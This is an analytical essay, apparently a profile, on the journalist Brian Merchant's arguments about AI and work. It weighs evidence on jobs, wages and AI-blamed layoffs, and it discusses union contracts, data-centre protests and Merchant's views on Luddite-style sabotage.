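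Merchant also hears from programmers who used to write code they were proud of and now supervise AI that writes it. They lose interest in the work even when their pay stays the same. Bateman had noticed in Merchant's stories that many bosses ordered staff to use AI without a clear business reason. Merchant agreed and blamed managers' fear of missing out, though he thought the enthusiasm was starting to fade as companies saw what they were spending.

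Finally, Merchant discussed AI washing, in which a company blames AI for layoffs it wanted to make for other reasons. He pointed out that even Altman says many companies do it. AI washing somewhat weakens employers' leverage, because a worker who believes AI was only an excuse for the last round of layoffs has less reason to fear it when asking for a raise.

### "AI Killed My Job"

The series began in 2025 with tech workers and went on to translators, artists and copywriters. The December instalment, on copywriters, contains 12 accounts, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it "a tough read" (Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*). One of the 12 had expected a full career and had been able to give other people jobs, but then became "someone who edits AI". The writer calls AI "really dehumanizing" and is still "working through issues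 of self-worth". The passage gives no figures for lost income, but it describes a loss that wage data would miss. It also suggests that when one copywriter's business declines, others can lose work too, because a freelancer who now edits AI drafts no longer has enough clients to need help.

The tech workers' instalment includes people laid off by CrowdStrike and Dropbox under what Merchant calls "AI-first" strategies. A Google employee described watching colleagues put AI-generated code into critical systems. Google told Charter that AI generated about 30 percent of its code, that engineers reviewed it rigorously, and that its chief executive estimated a 10 percent gain in engineering speed.

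Merchant had hundreds of responses by the summer of 2025 and has called the sample "a little bit self selecting", which is an understatement. He asked for stories from people AI had affected, under a title that presumes it did harm, so a translator who earns more with AI had little reason to write in. He also told Charter that he had expected to find managers squeezing more work out of people, and that he did find it. Such accounts can show that these things happen and how, but not how often.

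The selection does make one of his findings more credible. A series called "AI Killed My Job" should attract people who lost their jobs, yet Merchant says he mostly heard about managers using AI to speed up work. If even this sample contains more worsened jobs than lost ones, AI has probably made work worse for more people than it has put out of work.

### Hiring and wages

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. Stanford researchers led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. According to the summary of their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was more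 stable. A simple explanation is that fewer juniors can now do the same drafting, searching and coding. An employer can shrink a team without layoffs by hiring fewer graduates.

The timing raises doubts about that explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, studied monthly American unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that language models could affect. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers such as builders. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

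Frank and colleagues found that the change tracked interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In a statistical model without interest rates, exposure to AI seems to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the effect almost vanished.

Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who may not qualify for benefits, so the same team also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses were more closely related to what language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered highly exposed jobs had higher starting pay.

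This is good evidence that something other than generative AI started the decline, but weaker evidence that AI added nothing later, because high interest rates and the spread of ChatGPT overlapped for much of the period and their effects are hard to separate. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release. The data also end in 2025, before the most capable current models came out. Frank has posts at a university and at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, but the method doesn't depend on trusting Microsoft.

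For Merchant, wages matter more than the date of the decline. If employers everywhere were using AI as leverage, pay in exposed jobs should lag behind pay in other jobs. Frank and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no measurable effect on earnings, even though chatbot use was nearly universal in workplaces that supported it. An American study they cite found small wage gains and no fall in job openings. Denmark is a poor place to look for leverage because collective agreements cover most workers there, but that doesn't explain the American result. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do decided that more white-collar work could be automated but did not change their hiring plans. These findings are evidence against leverage as a general explanation of AI's effect on pay so far.

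They are much weaker evidence against his account of particular trades. Merchant himself says creative workers are a small part of the workforce, so their pay could collapse without moving a national average. Freelancers make up much of the illustration, copywriting and translation trades, and clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Payroll records and ordinary unemployment claims also leave out most freelancers.

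The evidence is better for translation. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labour markets after Google launched its Translate app. Translator employment declined in areas where more people adopted the app, and better machine translation also reduced the demand for foreign languages in other jobs. The comparison between areas makes a nationwide cause such as interest rates less likely. Much of this happened before generative AI, so ChatGPT cannot have started it, but the translators' experience supports Merchant's view that people can lose work to a machine long before it is as good as they are.

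### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The firm counted 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to November 2026, up 160 percent from the same months of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 21 percent of all announced cuts, but less than a tenth of one percent of American jobs.

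Meanwhile, total cuts fell by 41 percent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*). More than half of the drop came from government, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts in the same months of 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in 2026. The total is therefore little help in judging whether private companies were replacing people, even though one would expect a growing share of a shrinking total if companies were giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

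The monthly figures are also erratic. Cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November, to 20,992, far more than AI itself improved in that time. Much of the jump probably came from Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, since the company is based in Ohio, where employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)). This weakens a common explanation that technology companies are using AI to excuse their overhiring during the pandemic.

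Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that the count records the reasons employers gave and does not measure causes. It quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, who sees no mass replacement in the data. Merchant's claim that many of the companies citing AI are using it as an excuse is reasonable, but nobody knows how many are. Measuring this "AI washing" would require following those companies to find out whether their sales were already falling and whether they later refilled the posts.

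### Would the problem burn itself out?

Bateman objected that if companies are mainly using AI as an excuse to cut costs and the technology flops, the excuse should stop working fairly quickly. Merchant granted that AI is useful for writing code, although people still have to check the code for errors and security holes. He was unsure whether AI would be central to the average office in ten years or remain "a little more peripheral". He answered the charge that he thinks AI doesn't work, but didn't explain what would happen to workers if it fails.

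He had given a better answer to Charter. Klarna, a payments company, had announced that AI would replace 700 call-centre workers. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that Klarna was testing a scheme to hire people for customer-support gigs. It also kept the chatbot. Merchant describes this as replacing salaried staff with cheaper, less secure contractors. On that reading, workers may not get their old jobs back even if the technology disappoints. But the case also partly supports Bateman, because poor quality did force Klarna to change course.

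Merchant told Bateman that generative AI is teaching people to accept errors 10 percent of the time, and wondered whether 96 percent accuracy would be good enough for most tasks. He gave no source for the 10 percent, and no single figure could be right for all models and tasks. A model that completes half of the METR tasks that take a person 27 hours will fail far less often on a task that takes a person five minutes. Merchant's figure is probably too high for easy questions and too low for programming work that takes several days.

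His question about 96 percent is still a good one. Suppose a job has ten steps, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If each step has a 10 percent chance of error, independent of the others, the job comes out right only 35 percent of the time. At 4 percent, it comes out right 66 percent of the time. Models and people can catch some of these mistakes, but that costs money. An employer would also want to know how often the person who used to do the job got it wrong, which Merchant doesn't discuss.

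### Cheap translation and its customers

Many buyers will accept more errors for a lower price. Bateman suggested that much of the economy may work this way, with most people choosing the cheap or free version and a smaller premium trade surviving alongside it. Merchant's illustrators fit this pattern, since a company that needs a picture for an internal presentation is this kind of buyer. A mediocre product can therefore harm workers more than you would expect from its quality. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones is optimistic that automation always leaves important work that only people can do, but his one nightmare scenario involves mediocre AI rather than superintelligence.

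Bateman then asked whether the conflict was between workers and bosses, or between workers and consumers. Human interpreters are skilled but expensive, hard to schedule and quick to tire, so a long meeting may need two. As a customer, he would be very excited by a good live translation device. Merchant, who was in France, said he was using Google Translate there, and that similar software had let him read ramen-ordering machines in Japan. He welcomed this because no tourist would have hired an interpreter to order lunch, so the software had created a new market without taking anyone's work. He objected to AI when it competed with people in an existing market, but admitted that he didn't know how consumers could have the savings without harming workers.

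New and existing markets are hard to separate in practice. Tourists can order lunch with the same app whose spread Frey and Llanos-Paredes linked to falling translator employment. Google could not have offered it to travellers and kept it from the clients of translation agencies. Rules could govern how an agency treats its translators, but they would not help a translator whose former client now uses the app directly.

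Merchant also argued that today's AI prices are misleading. Uber used its investors' money to undercut competitors and then raised fares. AI companies may be doing the same, so customers who welcome low prices now could later face higher ones and have fewer professionals to turn to. This is a serious concern for products sold below cost, but it applies less to basic translation, which Google has offered free for about 20 years.

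Bateman ended this part of the argument with an example from his own life. He loves his neighbourhood's cooperative grocery, which pays a living wage and where he has seen no staff turnover in three years, but it is so expensive that he increasingly shops at an ordinary supermarket. Merchant called the cooperative an extreme example and said that a world "awash" in cheap goods could do with fewer of them. His point is easier to accept for online junk than for groceries or translation, where higher prices would most hurt poorer customers, many of whom are workers themselves.

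## What he tells workers and communities to do

Merchant is more certain about what people should resist than about what they should build instead. In September 2023 he said on Tech Won't Save Us that "just saying no has immense power". When he returned to Hayes's podcast in the summer of 2026, he called refusal "step one" and kept asking what came after it.

Hayes had raised the subject by complaining about people who announce online that they never use AI and judge those who do. She said neither habit builds power. Some of the AI users she had interviewed were following orders at work, and some were disabled people who felt that nobody else wanted to hear about their problems. Merchant agreed, adding that some people who protest against data centers use AI at home and are not hypocrites for it. On the podcast Crazy Town, he said that he tests AI for his reporting but otherwise avoids it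 (Resilience's *Even AI Chatbots Hate Us* (2025)). He advised listeners to organise, starting by talking with colleagues when an employer brings in AI.

This follows from his account of AI at work, since an employee whose boss demands AI can't opt out the way a consumer can. He does think public shaming helps in the creative industries, where AI output carries a stigma. But shaming only works when the public sees the pictures or text, and the illustrators he interviewed were mostly losing work that the public doesn't see.

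### Union contracts

His main remedy for workers is a union contract. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, he told Marx that the writers' and actors' demands were red lines: no scripts generated by AI and no AI copies of an actor's likeness, "just a hard no". He called this a Luddite tactic, and in 2025 he said the writers' strike had worked.

It worked, though the unions won limits on AI rather than a complete ban. Under the writers' 2023 contract, a studio can't make a writer use AI or treat AI-generated text as source material to reduce the writer's credit. It must also disclose any AI material it gives a writer, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* mentions. These terms address the writers' fear that studios would pay them less to fix AI drafts, but writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The actors won what RedShark News calls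 "consent-and-payment terms", which let a studio copy an actor who agrees and gets paid.

Both unions ratified new contracts in 2026. Producers must now show that a wholly synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this test, backed by arbitration, to keep AI actors rare. That depends on what arbitrators accept as value, and a producer could probably find an artistic reason for a choice that also saves money. The writers' 2023 terms stay in force until May 2030 except where the new contract amends them, and The A.V. Club found little about AI in the union's summary of the changes. Rules that the writers negotiated in ChatGPT's first year will have to apply to much better systems. A contract also can't make studios hire, and Writers Guild of America East's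 *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) mentions "industry contraction".

Merchant gave Bateman another example, the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and E&E News. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. People must also oversee any AI used in newsgathering.

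The guild filed its first grievances in August 2024, over two products. One posted unedited summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers, some with "glaring errors", and no editor checked them. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract both times, and the company later agreed to shut down both products (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The union had announced its victory by May 2026, but Merchant seems not to have known this in July, when he told Bateman that the dispute had gone to the National Labor Relations Board, where they had been "sorting it out".

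So his best example is stronger than he thought, but still narrow. The guild waited 15 months for a ruling, and its contract gives it a right to bargain but no veto. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival" human accuracy. If the tools improve, the complaint about errors will weaken, but the company will still have to give the guild notice. At the Seattle Times, management has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Journalists there picketed on 30 September because copy editors and photographers had no such protection, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026).

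The larger limit is that few Americans belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 10 percent of employees as union members in 2024, and about 6 percent in the private sector. American labour law also gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively, which excludes most of the freelance translators, illustrators and copywriters whom Merchant considers the worst hit. He acknowledges that many workers have no access to a union and hopes dislike of AI will help unions recruit them.

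He blames some of the slow progress on union officials, who he says are "timid" about looking like Luddites. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) also describes rank-and-file members pushing back against leaders who embrace AI. But timidity can't be the only reason for the split, because some unions, such as those in construction, have members who build data centers.

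### Data centers

Merchant told Hayes that the campaigns against data centers "are winning". He had attended a city hall meeting in Monterey Park, a city of about 62,000 people outside Los Angeles, where an Australian firm, HMC Capital, wanted to build a 250,000-square-foot data center. Entertainment workers had joined health care workers, students and homeowners to oppose it. The council shelved the proposal in December 2025 and imposed a moratorium in January, and the firm withdrew in April, according to CBS News and The Real Deal (2026). On 2 June residents voted by 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers from the city (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). Only another public vote can lift the ban.

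He also said he thought that at one point 30 percent of the data centers facing sustained opposition had been cancelled. If anything, that is too low, since a review by the news site Heatmap puts the share at about 40 percent, according to Gizmodo. Both figures cover only projects that faced sustained opposition, though, and residents may fight longest where they have some hope of winning. Heatmap counted only two cancellations caused by local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026)).

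The tracking project Data Center Watch gives a much bigger number, finding that protesters blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026 (Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026)). But a delayed data center may still open. *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, from CP&DR, a publication for California planners, says such protests "rarely prevail". Merchant and CP&DR could both be right if most data centers never meet sustained opposition.

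It is less clear what these victories do for workers. Gizmodo reports that opponents most often object to a data center's water use, followed by its energy consumption and higher electricity prices. An employer in Monterey Park can still replace a copywriter with AI that runs in another state. Merchant argues that the campaigns bring together people who can later fight AI at work. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) partly supports him, calling the local fights a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. Still, a cattle rancher and a union organiser can agree to stop a data center without agreeing about anything else, and Merchant admits that nobody has yet worked out how to keep the coalitions together.

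The protesters' varied politics help Merchant answer the accusation that Chinese business interests are paying for the protests. He told Hayes that many of the protesters probably watch Fox News, which he says has pushed that accusation hardest.

### Breaking machines

At the Luddite Tribunals, which Merchant has helped to run in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, a panel of journalists, academics or activists puts a device on trial. The audience can bring devices too. The panel debates whether the technology harms or benefits society, then votes thumbs up or down. If the vote goes against the device, someone smashes it with a hammer. The journalist Ed Ongweso Jr. destroyed a Ring doorbell camera. Merchant considers Ring cameras an "open-and-shut case" because they share footage with the police. The labour scholar Veena Dubal smashed an iPhone.

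A laptop is harder to judge, since it lets a dissident publish but may come from an exploitative supply chain. Part of the difficulty is that a tribunal has to pass one verdict on the object, whereas Merchant's whole defence of the Luddites is that they objected to how owners used machines. He values the argument that comes before the verdict, and people lose only devices they have volunteered.

Outside the tribunals, he has clearly endorsed one kind of sabotage. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis without damaging them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. He told Scientific American that such tactics were "completely justified" when governments ignored the public and would not give basic assurances about a new technology.

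He has been more careful about destruction. After a crowd burned a Waymo robotaxi in early 2024, the writer Douglas Rushkoff interviewed him about the Luddites. In the published conversation, *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?* (Rushkoff, 2024), Merchant talks about history and emphasises that the cloth workers tried many other things before breaking machines. In 2026 he told Hayes that Flock cameras, which read license plates for the police, were attracting more outright sabotage than any other device, from Oregon to San Diego to Virginia. He said that officers had used the system to stalk former partners and that immigration agents had used its data to find people. "People are on the side of the saboteurs," he said. He obviously sympathises with them, but he was describing public feeling and did not urge listeners to join in.

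He came closest to a general defence on Crazy Town, where he found a strain of Luddism in Andreas Malm's book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*. He described it as a willingness to dismantle fossil-fuel infrastructure if peaceful methods fail, and suggested that the climate crisis might be such a case.

In each case his condition is that peaceful methods have failed. That makes the cones easier to defend than attacks on Flock cameras. San Francisco could not keep robotaxis off its streets, because California regulates them, but cities sign the contracts for Flock cameras and can cancel those contracts. Monterey Park shows that residents can change a council's mind. The Luddites also wrote to a factory owner before breaking his machines, telling him how to avoid the raid. Someone who wrecks a camera at night gives the city no such chance, and its taxpayers may have to pay for a new one.

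Rushkoff has a more basic objection. He can't condone violence "even against stuff", because he thinks attacks on infrastructure lead to attacks on people. They don't always, and the objection hardly applies to a traffic cone, but the Luddites did go from breaking frames to killing a factory owner. The risk is also current. In *Silicon Valley Is Losing Control w/ Brian Merchant*, Lorenz (2026) introduces the conversation by mentioning burning data centers and people celebrating an attack on Sam Altman's house.

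Merchant told Marx in 2023 that workers weren't smashing machines "because they don't have to", since they had unions and, for the most part, a democracy.

### Democratic control

Merchant's last recommendation is what Bateman calls the third way, in which new machinery comes in but the people who work with it have a real say over the conditions. He told Bateman that whether things turn out well depends on how much democratic control workers have over the technology.

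He also likes a proposal from the Luddites' time to tax machine-made cloth. As he describes it, owners would have paid tax on the extra cloth a machine made compared with a skilled worker, and part of the money would have supported workers. If a weaver made 10 yards in a week and a machine made 40, for example, the owner would have paid tax on 30. The owner could still have profited from the machine, but couldn't have cut prices as far or as fast.

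The idea is attractive and does not depend on the goodwill of factory owners. It would be harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of the extra yard. A thousand words of machine translation may have taken a job from a translator or helped a tourist who would never have hired one. A tax on all AI use would be simpler, but it would charge the tourist too.

Bateman objected to the third way by pointing to his cooperative grocery, whose high prices made him unsure that an economy run like it would be better. But he said that the store is owned by the people who shop there, so it isn't evidence of what happens when workers control the machinery. Higher prices are still a concern, because workers with a real say over new technology will sometimes use that say to protect their own jobs at the customer's expense, as the old apprenticeship rules did.

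Looking beyond the workplace, Merchant mentioned to Hayes the economic writer Aaron Benanav, who has proposed cooperatives or councils that would decide how to develop technology on grounds other than profit. He also wondered whether society could confine generative AI to something like a public university, where scientists would study it and people with a good reason to use it could go. On Crazy Town he had imagined a single publicly governed supercomputer working on climate science, in place of nine corporate ones.

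A public AI laboratory is quite feasible, but the technology can't be confined to it, because anyone with a good enough computer can already download a capable model and run it at home. Hayes offered a more modest example, a language model that Māori people control and use to preserve their language. That gives a community power over one system without anyone having to abolish the others.

Merchant told Hayes, "I honestly don't have the answers here." Talking to Bateman, he said he ought to spend more time writing a political manifesto, but that for now the way to the middle ground was to get more workers into unions. He found few societies in 200 years that had managed automation well, so his case for democratic control rests mostly on how badly automation has gone without it.

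### The China objection

Bateman also objected that if the United States restrains AI, countries that don't will outcompete it, and China might gain a military advantage. Merchant called the China argument "90% plus specious", a way for AI companies to win deregulation or government contracts. He also thought the comparison with the Luddites broke down here, because no rival nation was racing England to build factories. That is too simple, since Britain worried enough about foreign competitors to ban the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843.

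Bateman granted that the companies had selfish motives and asked about the other 10 percent. Merchant said nothing worried him less. He asked what China would do with AI that was worse than what the United States was already doing, citing reports that the American military had used Anthropic's model Claude in its campaigns in Venezuela and Iran. He was more worried that AI makes killing easier by letting everyone involved feel less responsible for choosing the target, and he said a system doesn't have to work well to have that effect.

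That is a serious concern, but it doesn't answer Bateman. Someone can think the United States uses AI badly and still not want the country to be weaker than China in a war. Merchant also didn't address the economic half of the question, although it matters more to his programme. If a union contract makes translation more expensive in one country, clients can send the work to another.

He could have pointed out that most of his remedies would barely affect a race with China. Politico's duty to give its journalists 60 days' notice does not slow anyone's research, and neither do the limits on synthetic actors. One small city's data center ban makes no difference to national computing capacity either, but if hundreds of cities followed Monterey Park, American companies would have fewer places to train and run their models. Merchant therefore most needs a better answer about China for the data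 center campaigns, which are the ones he finds most exciting.
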